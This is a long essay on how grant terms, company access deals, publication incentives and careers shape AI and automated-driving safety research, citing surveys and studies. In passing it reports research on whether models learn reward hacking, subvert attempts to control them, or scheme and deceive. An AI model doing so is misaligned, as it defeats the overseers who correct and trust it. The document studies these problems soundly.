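Some companies offer academics computing power, sometimes with suggestions about how to use it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) listed research the company found promising and offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, a service for training models whose weights can be downloaded. The company had recently released two such models of its own.

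The first heading, on making models safer to release, includes filtering hazardous material out of training data and building safeguards that survive later training. Under alignment failures, the company asks when training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave more broadly, and when models learn reward hacking. The heading on measuring risk covers the most harm a determined attacker could do with a released model, and how much of that harm was already possible without it.

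The list is sensible, and some of the answers could embarrass the company. For example, a study of what attackers gain from a released model might suggest that the developer shouldn't have released it. The company also calls the list "non-exhaustive on purpose", and the application instructions, Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*, invite work on models with open or closed weights.

The credits may narrow the choice of topic more than the list does. They pay for training models, so they can't fund interviews with lonely teenagers about chatbots. An earlier offer, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, had the same limitation but did not focus on safety. It gave grants from $5,000 for research that involved training open-weight language models. The newer offer will probably attract mostly people who already do such research, because the credits expire after a year and can't pay a student's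 salary.

The publication rules are more worrying than the topics. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), researchers must send the company a copy of any work that uses its materials or mentions it, and they can't publish until it approves in writing. The terms set no deadline for the company to answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. Carnegie Mellon's standard terms, by comparison, let a sponsor delay a paper by at most 90 days.

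The researchers also need the company's approval to acknowledge the grant, even if a journal requires them to disclose it. The company may only want to check for confidential details and misuse of its name. It claims no ownership of the papers and requires an open licence for anything researchers publish. A separate agreement with a university can override the grant terms, so a professor who wants the credits would be wise to ask for one.

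### Who gets inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

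OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The published terms differ a lot.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people on site, with company equipment and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying training, evaluations and internal use within agreed limits | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits on the work |
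| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and their raw reasoning | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can redact. Together, these terms improve on METR's earlier arrangement with AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies shared their most capable internal models, then decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

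Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away its authority at any time. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic published its terms a month after Gyges wrote this. METR's right to publish its findings without a veto answers part of his criticism, but it doesn't give METR any power to make Anthropic act on them.

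OpenAI's programme disappointed people for a different reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not "employee-like". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but says the company hasn't kept Altman's promise. That criticism seems fair, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027.

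OpenAI also has some say over what the evaluators study. Two months earlier, it had published four areas for outside assessors to test, along with principles that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project that grew out of Apollo's existing research. Apollo's staff will study whether training encourages models to subvert attempts to control them, whether tests can detect this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on similar questions, so OpenAI seems to have chosen an evaluator with a suitable agenda rather than given it a new one.

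Transluce's agreement could provide better evidence of how access affects research. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This would document questions that researchers wanted to study and couldn't, whereas a student who gives up after a few emails leaves no such record.

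None of the evaluators named in these announcements is a university. The terms wouldn't suit most academics, because six weeks is a short time in a doctorate and a student can't build a thesis on results about a model that nobody may discuss in public. A professor who wants to study how frontier training goes wrong may do better to join one of these organisations, or to choose a question that can be studied with downloadable weights.

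### What the public can see

Driving companies keep their data private, but outsiders can see some failures because they happen in public. Passers-by can film a robotaxi that blocks a junction. California requires companies to file a form after a collision and has a web page where anyone can report an incident. Volunteers keep a record of deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot.

These reports contain little detail. Sandhaus and colleagues complain that even the most comprehensive crash datasets lack the car's speed at impact and its detailed movements. Europe requires event recorders in highly automated vehicles, but these don't capture the full context either, and outsiders will need a court order to get the data. Still, researchers can learn from these reports roughly where and when something went wrong, and regulators can use them to ask the company for the missing details.

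A frontier model's public chat service is its closest equivalent to a public road, where anyone can find a failure and publish it. But most conversations have no witnesses, and a user who gets bad advice may never realise it. Outsiders also don't know how many conversations take place, so they can't calculate a failure rate like crashes per mile.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to observe, and the failures that alignment researchers fear most could happen in these models. A driverless car on a private test track can't hit a member of the public, but the models Apollo worries about could do serious harm before anyone outside the company has used them.

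For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to California's collision form would be a public incident report. A California law passed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but exempts the reports from public-records requests. A report that academics could use would give the model's version, what the model did, how the company found out, and roughly how much people had been using it.

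It would also need to say how good the company's monitoring is. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents, but one detects 80 and the other detects 20. If both report honestly, the company with better monitoring looks four times as dangerous. This is less of a problem for serious car crashes, which are hard to miss. For AI incidents, an embedded evaluator could estimate how many the monitors miss, and academics could then use the published reports without having to work inside the company.

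## How publishing and careers reward some safety problems over others

Even if companies published incident reports that academics could use, someone would have to spend a year or two analysing them, often a doctoral student who needs a job afterwards. Universities hire and promote researchers largely for papers in respected venues, so a student has to consider how soon work on a problem will produce such a paper, as well as how much the problem matters.

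### Why six small projects beat two large ones

The most prestigious venues in computer science are usually conferences. Work on a problem is easiest to publish there when the problem has a benchmark, a shared test that gives every method a comparable score. A student starts with data, code and a score to beat, and reviewers can quickly see whether the new method beat it.

Benchmark projects are also short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student has four years before looking for a job, and that a leading conference accepts 30% of papers of the student's standard. A benchmark project takes eight months, so there is time for six. A study of how drivers take back control from a car takes two years, so there is time for two. If the student submits each paper once and the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one acceptance is

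$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

where $q$ is the chance that the conference accepts a paper and $n$ is the number of papers. That gives 88% for the benchmark projects and 51% for the driver studies. The driver studies would need an acceptance rate of about 66% to be equally safe for the student's career. Resubmitting rejected papers narrows the gap, but it takes months that the student may not have.

Luck in peer review makes short projects even more attractive. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that about 60% of the papers accepted in the first review were rejected in the second. When decisions are this unpredictable, a sensible student submits several modest papers rather than staking a doctorate on one ambitious one.

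Publishing and careers reward validation poorly because it takes a long time, there is seldom a score to beat, and the result may apply to only one version of one company's software. If a student replicates an experiment and gets the same answer, reviewers will ask what is new. If the answer is different, the student has to persuade the reviewers, who may include the original researchers, that the mistake was in the original work. Studies with human participants need recruits, ethics approval and usually payments before they produce any results.

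### What a carmaker's engineers wanted to know

If these incentives matter, we would expect academics to produce many new testing methods and much less evidence about whether the testing is enough. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) compared research with what engineers at one carmaker wanted from it. They don't name the company, but two of the four researchers work at Volvo Cars.

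Four of the company's engineers and other specialists proposed 12 questions about testing automated vehicles. Five people, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated each question out of five. Two tied for first with an average of 4.4. Both concerned "end-to-end" driving systems, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, without separate modules for perception and planning. The carmaker wanted to know how this design should change its testing, and how to argue that the testing was complete.

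The researchers searched for papers on both questions, found 1,389, and kept the 17 that dealt directly with testing end-to-end systems. Only one was about completeness, and the other 16 were about testing methods. All 16 mainly offered ways to generate critical scenarios, situations where the car is likely to fail.

The 16-to-1 split partly reflects the use of separate searches for the two topics. The search on testing methods used broader terms and returned 1,230 papers, while the search on completeness returned 159. If the completeness search had yielded relevant papers at the same rate, it would have found about two. The review also excluded work on completeness that wasn't specifically about end-to-end systems, though academics have written about completeness for automated driving in general.

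The similarity among the 16 papers on methods is more telling. The search terms didn't mention scenarios, and the carmaker had asked how a change of design affects testing, but none of the papers was mainly about that question. A scenario generator suits a doctoral student well because it runs in a simulator and the student can report that it found more crashes than the previous generator. One of the 16 also estimated how often a system would fail in realistic traffic, which is closer to validation.

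At a workshop, 21 of the company's staff discussed the papers and found most of them relevant. They liked one that put a misleading pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours hide real pedestrians from their system. They were less impressed by a method that altered individual pixels, since a real camera might never record such an image. Several methods needed long chains of software that would be hard to fit into the company's tools. Many of the company's recorded scenarios also couldn't be freely modified.

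The staff also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. Building one would largely be replication, since it would mean getting other people's software to run and checking whether it works as well as they reported. A student could probably publish another generator more quickly.

Song and colleagues studied one company, and a single voter could have changed the ranking. The third-place question, whether simulations are realistic enough to trust, averaged 4.2, which with five voters is one point less in total than the winners. The review is decent evidence that academics had left this carmaker's main questions largely unanswered, but Song and colleagues did not ask the academics why.

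### The trolley problem

The ethics of self-driving cars shows a similar gap, and the academics who study it are often philosophers. In the trolley problem, a thought experiment, someone must choose between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and diverting it so that it kills one. In the driving version, a crash is unavoidable and the car's software has to choose whom to harm.

*Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 238 academic articles on the ethics of autonomous vehicles and found that more than half mentioned the trolley problem. The researchers then looked for the same subject in company documents. Of the 66 companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles in California in June 2020, 29 had suitable reports, 86 in all. The researchers read these reports with a list of 21 ethical issues, then checked their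 reading with a keyword search.

None of the reports discussed a trolley case. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of humans ahead of its cargo, which is an easier choice than one between people. Other companies wrote about testing rare situations in simulation, or about slowing down where a parked car might hide a child.

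Both groups gave safety a high priority, so they differed mainly over which part of safety to discuss. A trolley case assumes that the car can predict exactly what will result from each choice, and that it can still steer but can't avoid a crash. Engineers rarely face such a choice, and they would rather make the car brake earlier.

Philosophers reasonably reply that automated cars will still crash sometimes, and that a manoeuvre that protects one person can put another at slightly more risk. In one example from the literature, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Software needs some policy for such cases, even if nobody calls it a moral principle.

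The companies' silence is also weak evidence that the problem is unimportant. They wrote these reports for investors, customers and regulators, and carmakers are unlikely to want to tell customers whom their cars would hit in an unavoidable crash. Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies seemed to prefer designs that minimise their legal liability. The review also left out web pages and blog posts, and it included nothing from 37 permit holders. Academic mentions of the problem don't necessarily show support for studying it, since several of the articles argued that philosophers should discuss something else.

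Still, the trolley problem has career advantages for academics. An ethicist can write about it without a car, crash data or a company's permission, and philosophy reviewers already know the thought experiment. Of the 238 articles in the review, 195 were theoretical. To work out how much authority a remote operator should have over a stuck robotaxi, an ethicist would have to find out what remote operators do, and the companies control that information. The review doesn't test whether these advantages explain why ethicists write about the trolley problem, but this explanation fits the articles at least as well as the idea that philosophers misjudged what matters.

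### Advisers and studies of people

Alignment researchers often need to know how people respond to a model, but they too have easier ways to publish than studying people. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics why they seldom study people directly. The team surveyed 93 researchers, mostly recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and interviewed 17.

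In every discipline, more respondents thought studies with people would be useful than carried them out. They may value these studies less than this gap suggests, because they can say on a survey that they would like to do more fieldwork without having to do it.

Technical researchers were less keen on studies with people than researchers who study AI's social effects. For a serious risk that exists today, the survey's statistical model implies that the social researchers rated such studies 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks, while technical researchers rated them about 0.42 points more useful. For a serious future risk, the technical researchers' preference shrinks to 0.09 points. This is partly reasonable, because some future risks, such as human extinction, can't be tested in a trial.

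Some interviewees described advisers or institutions that discouraged this research. One said their mentors opposed working with human subjects, and two said their institutions didn't recognise its value. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" topics the student thought important while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This is the reverse of relabelling, since the student would change the work but keep the old description. Another, in a theoretical group, avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman."

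The survey doesn't suggest that careers are a large obstacle, although these accounts do. Respondents rated how much each of 12 barriers had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
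| Ethics compliance | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 |

The effect on careers ranked last of all 12, four of which the table omits. The simplest explanation is that career pressure matters a lot to a few people and little to most. The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues, so they were more likely to have argued with an adviser about it.

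The survey may also understate career pressure. It couldn't reach people who had left the field because their work didn't lead to a job, and people who never considered a human study had no career drawbacks to report. "Lack of time" may partly reflect career pressure too, because two years is a long time mainly for someone who needs several papers by the end of it. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a good result takes a few months.

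Money is a simpler obstacle. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Another dropped a planned $300,000 study combining neuroscience with human–AI interaction after losing a major grant. These are two people's figures, and many human studies cost far less, but changing what conferences accept would not have paid for the second project. Bo and colleagues, who all do human research, want funders to allow for its higher costs. They say the technical framing of the UK's Alignment Project call discourages such proposals, although its winners included economists.

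Reviewers also have good reasons to reject some of these studies. One interviewee, a policy manager, said existing trials of how people use AI were poorly designed and badly controlled. Companies also update models so often that a careful study may describe one that nobody uses any more, whereas a benchmark can be rerun on the new version.

### What an accepted paper is worth

When the student looks for a job, an accepted paper helps even when an equally good rejected one doesn't. Miserocchi and colleagues showed this using ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that also publishes rejected submissions and reviewers' scores. Papers with middling scores could be either accepted or rejected. The researchers studied about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, and gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their scores, age, past jobs and publications.

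Among authors not already working at one of six large technology firms, acceptance raised the probability of moving to one by about 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Acceptance led to more jobs at these firms for male students and more tenure-track jobs for female students. This is good evidence that acceptance itself has value, although some of the effect could be due to better papers, since the conference's organisers may have seen merits that the scores missed.

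The type of conference seems to matter too. Among new PhDs, each paper at an AI conference was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at one of the six firms, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs. A student who improves how cars detect cyclists can publish at a computer-vision conference, which counts as AI. One who studies how to test driving software would more naturally choose a software-engineering conference. Two students who care equally about safe cars may therefore attract different employers. These are correlations, and students who want to work at Google may choose topics that Google favors.

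The study doesn't show whether safety papers help more or less than others. It covers six firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM), so it misses moves to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Before tenure and after it

Academics who stay at a university have to raise money and get tenure. For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics in the US, the UK and Australia in 2022 and 2023. One said they would look more like a traditional humanities scholar if they were free to follow their own interests, but they had chosen to build a career their university would recognise and to "shape a research agenda that could get funded."

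The speaker reports this divergence directly, but worked in the humanities or social sciences. The interviewees also included computer scientists and other scientists, but the study didn't focus on alignment or driving. All of them belonged to university networks with "AI" in their branding, which people who had refused to adapt to the fashion for AI were presumably less likely to join. The published summary also doesn't include how many interviewees felt the same way as the speaker.

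Some of the other interviewees had adjusted their agendas to suit companies, while others had only changed how they described their work. One said that humanities researchers were "rebranding themselves" as experts in AI ethics because funders had money for it. Berman and colleagues put much of the responsibility on governments and universities, which reward academics for working with industry. Companies can benefit from these rewards without asking for anything.

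The job market can keep shaping professors' research long after they get tenure, because students do much of the work in a lab and still need jobs. An adviser who steers a student away from a three-year validation study may be giving kind and accurate advice, even if the adviser wants to know the result. Tenure should still make slow projects less risky for a professor's own career, and Myers and Tham found that longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

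### Leaving for a company

Many researchers never reach that point. Among people who finished a PhD in 2005, 26% were on the tenure track three years later and 5% worked at one of the six firms. For those who finished in 2020, the figures were 15% and 11%.

Pay is an obvious reason for AI researchers to leave universities for industry. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts postdoc pay at roughly $50,000 a year and pay for most researchers at frontier companies at around $1 million. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that linked 42,000 American AI researchers to census records. The study found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, and that young researchers accounted for the growing number of moves out of universities.

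Professors who leave for industry get more attention, but there are fewer of them. Gofman and Jin, whose work appears in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), counted 221 who left North American universities for industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about 15 a year. A single company's hiring can still do a lot of damage at one university, as Uber's did at Carnegie Mellon.

*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025, in *AI & Society*) estimates that researchers about five years into their careers, with work among the most cited, were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The estimate comes from a statistical model built from nearly seven million papers. Sanders and Schneier (2026) give this full comparison in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, but it is often shortened to the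 claim that young stars are 100 times more likely to leave.

The comparison combines the effects of youth and fame, so it doesn't show that young researchers in general were 100 times more likely to go. It also doesn't measure how many left. If a typical veteran had a 0.02% chance of moving in a given year, the young star's chance would still be only 2%. Companies may be attracted by a researcher's topic rather than by citations, since a young researcher with many citations probably works on a topic that companies already want.

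It is less clear what happens to people's research after they move to industry. The census study found that those who moved permanently wrote 65% fewer papers a year. Miserocchi and colleagues found a fall of about 57% after five years, compared with people who took tenure-track jobs, with drops of 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Some people may have published more than usual just before moving in order to get hired, which would exaggerate the fall.

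The studies disagree about how the move affects the quality of research. Jurowetzki and colleagues report that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential afterward. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier study by Jurowetzki, found that citations rose at first and then faded. Miserocchi's team, however, found that people who moved to top firms produced more highly cited AI papers and fewer highly cited papers in other areas. One possible reason is that the six firms offer more computing power and more famous colleagues than most employers.

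Safety researchers who leave universities for companies may publish fewer papers without doing less research. A driving researcher who joins a robotaxi company can see data on near misses that no university could obtain, and may make the cars safer without publishing anything. An alignment researcher who joins an AI company may gain access to frontier models and still publish. But universities lose people who could check the companies' work, and students lose advisers who might have taught them how to do it.

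### Do academic standards narrow alignment research or discipline it?

Some alignment researchers think universities are a poor place to study the field's most important problems. Nobody has a benchmark for whether a model much more capable than its overseers still shares their goals. A student who needs a conference paper will probably study whether today's models refuse a particular kind of harmful request, because that experiment can produce a result by the deadline. The result may be useful, but even many such papers might do little to answer the question about more capable models.

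Benchmarks can also give companies influence over what students study. Nur Ahmed, who researches the AI industry, told MIT Sloan that postdoctoral work is more likely to follow industry's lead if industry's benchmarks prevail. An industry researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues complained of an "obsession with a single metric", in which people invent a 0-to-100 scale and then treat it as the definition of goodness.

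The case for academic standards is that alignment is unusually easy to be wrong about. Crash statistics will eventually expose a bad theory about driving, but a bad theory about machines that don't exist yet can last for years among people who find it convincing. Reviewers from outside that group ask what the key terms mean and what result would prove the theory wrong. Their questions matter more in a field where one funder makes so many of the choices, because an academic reviewer may be one of the few readers who doesn't share the funder's views.

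Reviewers don't always provide that discipline, as the NeurIPS experiment showed. More importantly, universities don't reward work simply for meeting scientific standards. Replication, validation and careful studies of people are at least as rigorous as another benchmark paper, and usually more so. If rigour were what universities rewarded, students would be eager to do this work. They are put off because novelty and speed are rewarded more, and alignment research could stop favouring those without becoming less scientific.

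The complaint about narrowing accurately describes how students choose problems, but it is a poor reason to exempt alignment research from outside criticism. A speculative paper should be publishable without a benchmark if it specifies what evidence would count against it. Some valuable ideas will be too vague to meet even that standard, and researchers outside universities are better placed to work on them until they are clearer.

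Sanders and Schneier want tenure committees to reward work such as advising governments and maintaining public software. A department could easily add replications and safety evaluations to that list. Its students would still have to apply for jobs at departments that don't reward this work, so the change would help them much more if several leading universities made it together.

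## What researchers say the priorities should be

A university that wanted to reward neglected safety research would first have to know which problems researchers consider most important. Most overviews of AI safety don't rank problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, records what its participants broadly agree on. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and ranked the results.

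### A ranking of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran the survey between December 2024 and March 2025. It invited 515 people, mostly lead authors on papers that exemplify the areas on its list. Only 53, or 10.3%, rated any areas.

Respondents chose the categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on *importance* was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). The statement on *tractability* was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings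 for each statement.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
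| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 72 | Control theory | 3.09 | 2.60 | 8.04 | 10–11 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Optimisation and loss landscapes | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The exact order near the top means little. Only three people rated the importance of the first area, and all of them strongly agreed. If one had chosen "agree" instead, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. The sixth area had 16 raters, so the case for making it a priority is stronger than for some areas above it. The broad pattern is more believable, with testing and monitoring models doing well and the general theory of machine learning doing badly.

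The scale also measures how sure people are that an area matters rather than how much they think it matters. Someone could strongly agree that two areas would each significantly reduce the risk while believing that one would reduce it ten times as much as the other.

The ranking also depends on the choice of $10 million and two years. Access control, which limits who can reach a model and through what interface, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th. On importance alone it would have tied for third. A government that could spend $500 million probably shouldn't pass over it, even if a small charity reasonably might.

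Most of the researchers funded by the National Science Foundation's safety programme specialise in control theory or formal verification. The low ranks of these fields in the survey seem to support a donor who thought the programme had missed its aim, although the survey was mainly about large language models. Someone who thinks control theory won't make a chatbot safe may still want it used in cars.

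Robotics and the robustness of vision systems, the areas closest to driving, had too few ratings to rank. For the same reason, O'Brien and colleagues dropped every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, along with tests of whether AI can automate AI research. We can't infer from these omissions that experts thought the areas unimportant.

The same institute had earlier predicted that AI companies would neglect three topics: multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design. The survey gives some indication of how important experts consider them. Several areas of multi-agent safety ranked near the top. Research on model organisms, which are models with deliberate faults, ranked 22nd, with 14 raters. The closest match to safety by design, "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", ranked 45th and divided experts more than any other area. Its average combines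 the ratings of people who think the approach could work and people who think it is close to hopeless.

About half of the 43 respondents who described themselves were academics. The published results don't separate academics from company employees, so the ranking can't show whether the two groups' priorities differ.

### The ranking beside published papers

We can compare these ranks with the institute's earlier count of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The comparison shows where the companies' research differs from the experts' ranking and where academics might fill a gap.

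The survey's areas are narrower than the topics in the count, so assigning areas to topics requires judgment. The table below uses two groupings. It averages the promise scores of the areas in each group and shows where that average would fall in the full ranking.

| Topic | Rank, narrow grouping | Rank, broad grouping | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 4th (3 areas) | 11th (6 areas) | About 9 |
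| Multi-agent safety | 12th (5 areas) | 24th (7 areas) | 0 |
| Interpretability | 13th (1 area) | 43rd (5 areas) | About 19 |

For evaluations, the narrow group includes tests covering weapons, deception and hacking, and the broad group adds general work on how to design evaluations. For multi-agent safety, the broad group adds two areas about incentives and communication between AI systems. For interpretability, the narrow group includes only validating and applying existing methods, while the broad group adds four areas, such as the study of a model's individual features and circuits.

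Interpretability could therefore be a fairly high priority or a middling one, depending on whether we judge it by its most promising area or by its average. If we use the narrow grouping for every topic, or the broad one for every topic, the experts' order is tests, multi-agent safety, interpretability. The companies' order by number of papers is interpretability, tests, multi-agent safety. Spearman's rank correlation is

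$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6(1+1+4)}{3(9-1)} = -0.5$$

which suggests that companies publish least where experts see most promise. But an analyst who took the narrow view of interpretability and the broad view of multi-agent safety would get an expert order of tests, interpretability, multi-agent safety. The correlation would then be +0.5, from the same ratings and the same papers. Three topics are far too few for a real estimate, but a longer list would involve many more choices like these.

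How research areas are grouped also affects the paper counts. Interpretability has about twice as many papers as tests for dangerous capabilities, but it covers five areas. It averages about four papers per area, compared with three per area for the tests.

The result for multi-agent safety is more reliable, because the count found no company papers on the topic, however the papers are grouped. Even allowing for the few papers the count missed, companies had published very little on a topic that experts ranked fairly high under both groupings.

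Funding figures have the same problem. O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted for benchmarks of AI agents on real-world tasks. They discuss it under evaluation methods, which ranked 14th. They link the sixth-ranked area, hidden abilities, to two of the 21 topics in a $40 million call for proposals. If the funder divided that money equally, the two topics would get about $3.8 million, less than a sixth of the $25 million for the lower-ranked area. But a benchmark of real-world tasks may also show that an agent can hack into a bank. Anyone who classed the $25 million as funding for tests of hacking ability would conclude that it went to a top-five priority.

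### Older surveys of autonomy and driving

A survey about aerospace autonomy, such as self-flying aircraft, offers a little more evidence of how academics' priorities differ from those of industry and government. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of three workshops for researchers and officials, describes the survey, which had 132 responses split roughly equally among the three groups. Academics considered machine learning the most important topic, while people in industry and government saw safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification as more pressing.

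The survey asked what universities should teach, so it is good evidence that academics and employers wanted different courses, but weaker evidence that they wanted different research. The difference looks like one that academic incentives would produce, since machine learning is easier to publish on than certification. But a professor might also put machine learning first because students need it before they can study anything else, and might expect them to learn certification at work. Only 30% of the respondents from industry and government were confident that new hires were ready for careers in autonomy.

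Dehman and Farooq (2021), in *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?*, asked experts about research on the narrow subject of automated vehicles and roadworks. They sent a list of topics to people chosen for their knowledge, and 16 academics and 15 people from industry rated each topic from 1 to 5. The results pool the two groups, so they can't show whether academics and industry disagreed.

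The highest-rated topic, at 4.21, was how human drivers behave around automated vehicles in a work zone, a topic Dehman and Farooq classed as "not researched". Pedestrians, cyclists and road workers came next, at 4.10, and were classed as "under-researched". Across the whole list, though, the importance experts gave a topic had little to do with how much it had been researched. Unresearched and under-researched topics both averaged about 3.8, and two moderately researched ones averaged 3.9.

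The experts also rated every topic above 3, the middle of the scale. Specialists had written the list for specialists, and the experts did not have to say which of two topics, such as roadworks and emergency vehicles, deserves more research.

Dehman and Farooq's figures show how much a search term can affect a paper count. In a large database of transport research, they found an average of 196 publications a year on work zones in the 2010s. Their search for "connected and automated vehicles at work zones" found 12 in total. The number of relevant papers was probably higher, because a paper on how cameras recognise traffic cones, for example, might never use that phrase.

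Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, surveyed 80 people with a professional interest in self-driving vehicles, 74% of whom had some role in developing them. They were a convenience sample, recruited through the researchers' contacts and specialist online forums, and almost 90% were men. The survey didn't rank research topics, but some answers bear on what driving safety research should aim for. Members of the public most often said that self-driving vehicles must be safer than the safest human driver, while the experts tended to accept a lower standard. Meeting the public's standard would take more evidence, so researchers who adopted it would have a much harder validation problem. The experts were also more worried than the public about the car handing control to a driver during a journey.

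All of these answers are about five years old or older. In more recent ratings, a carmaker's staff put the testing of end-to-end systems first, but only five people took part.

### Should safety research have a higher priority?

Larger surveys of AI researchers have used a simpler question. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with its current priority. They defined safety research for respondents as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities.

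Of the 1,329 people who were asked this question, 70% said "more" or "much more", up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Chance could easily explain the rise from 68% to 70%, but not the rise since 2016. AI Impacts, the research group that ran these surveys, ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* doesn't include any results from it.

The question didn't require respondents to say what society should do less of, or whether they would work on safety themselves. Grace and colleagues also asked about Stuart Russell's warning that a highly capable AI will deliver "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This problem is close to the central one in alignment, and 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yet respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. A researcher who holds both views could support more funding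 for alignment while continuing to work on computer vision.

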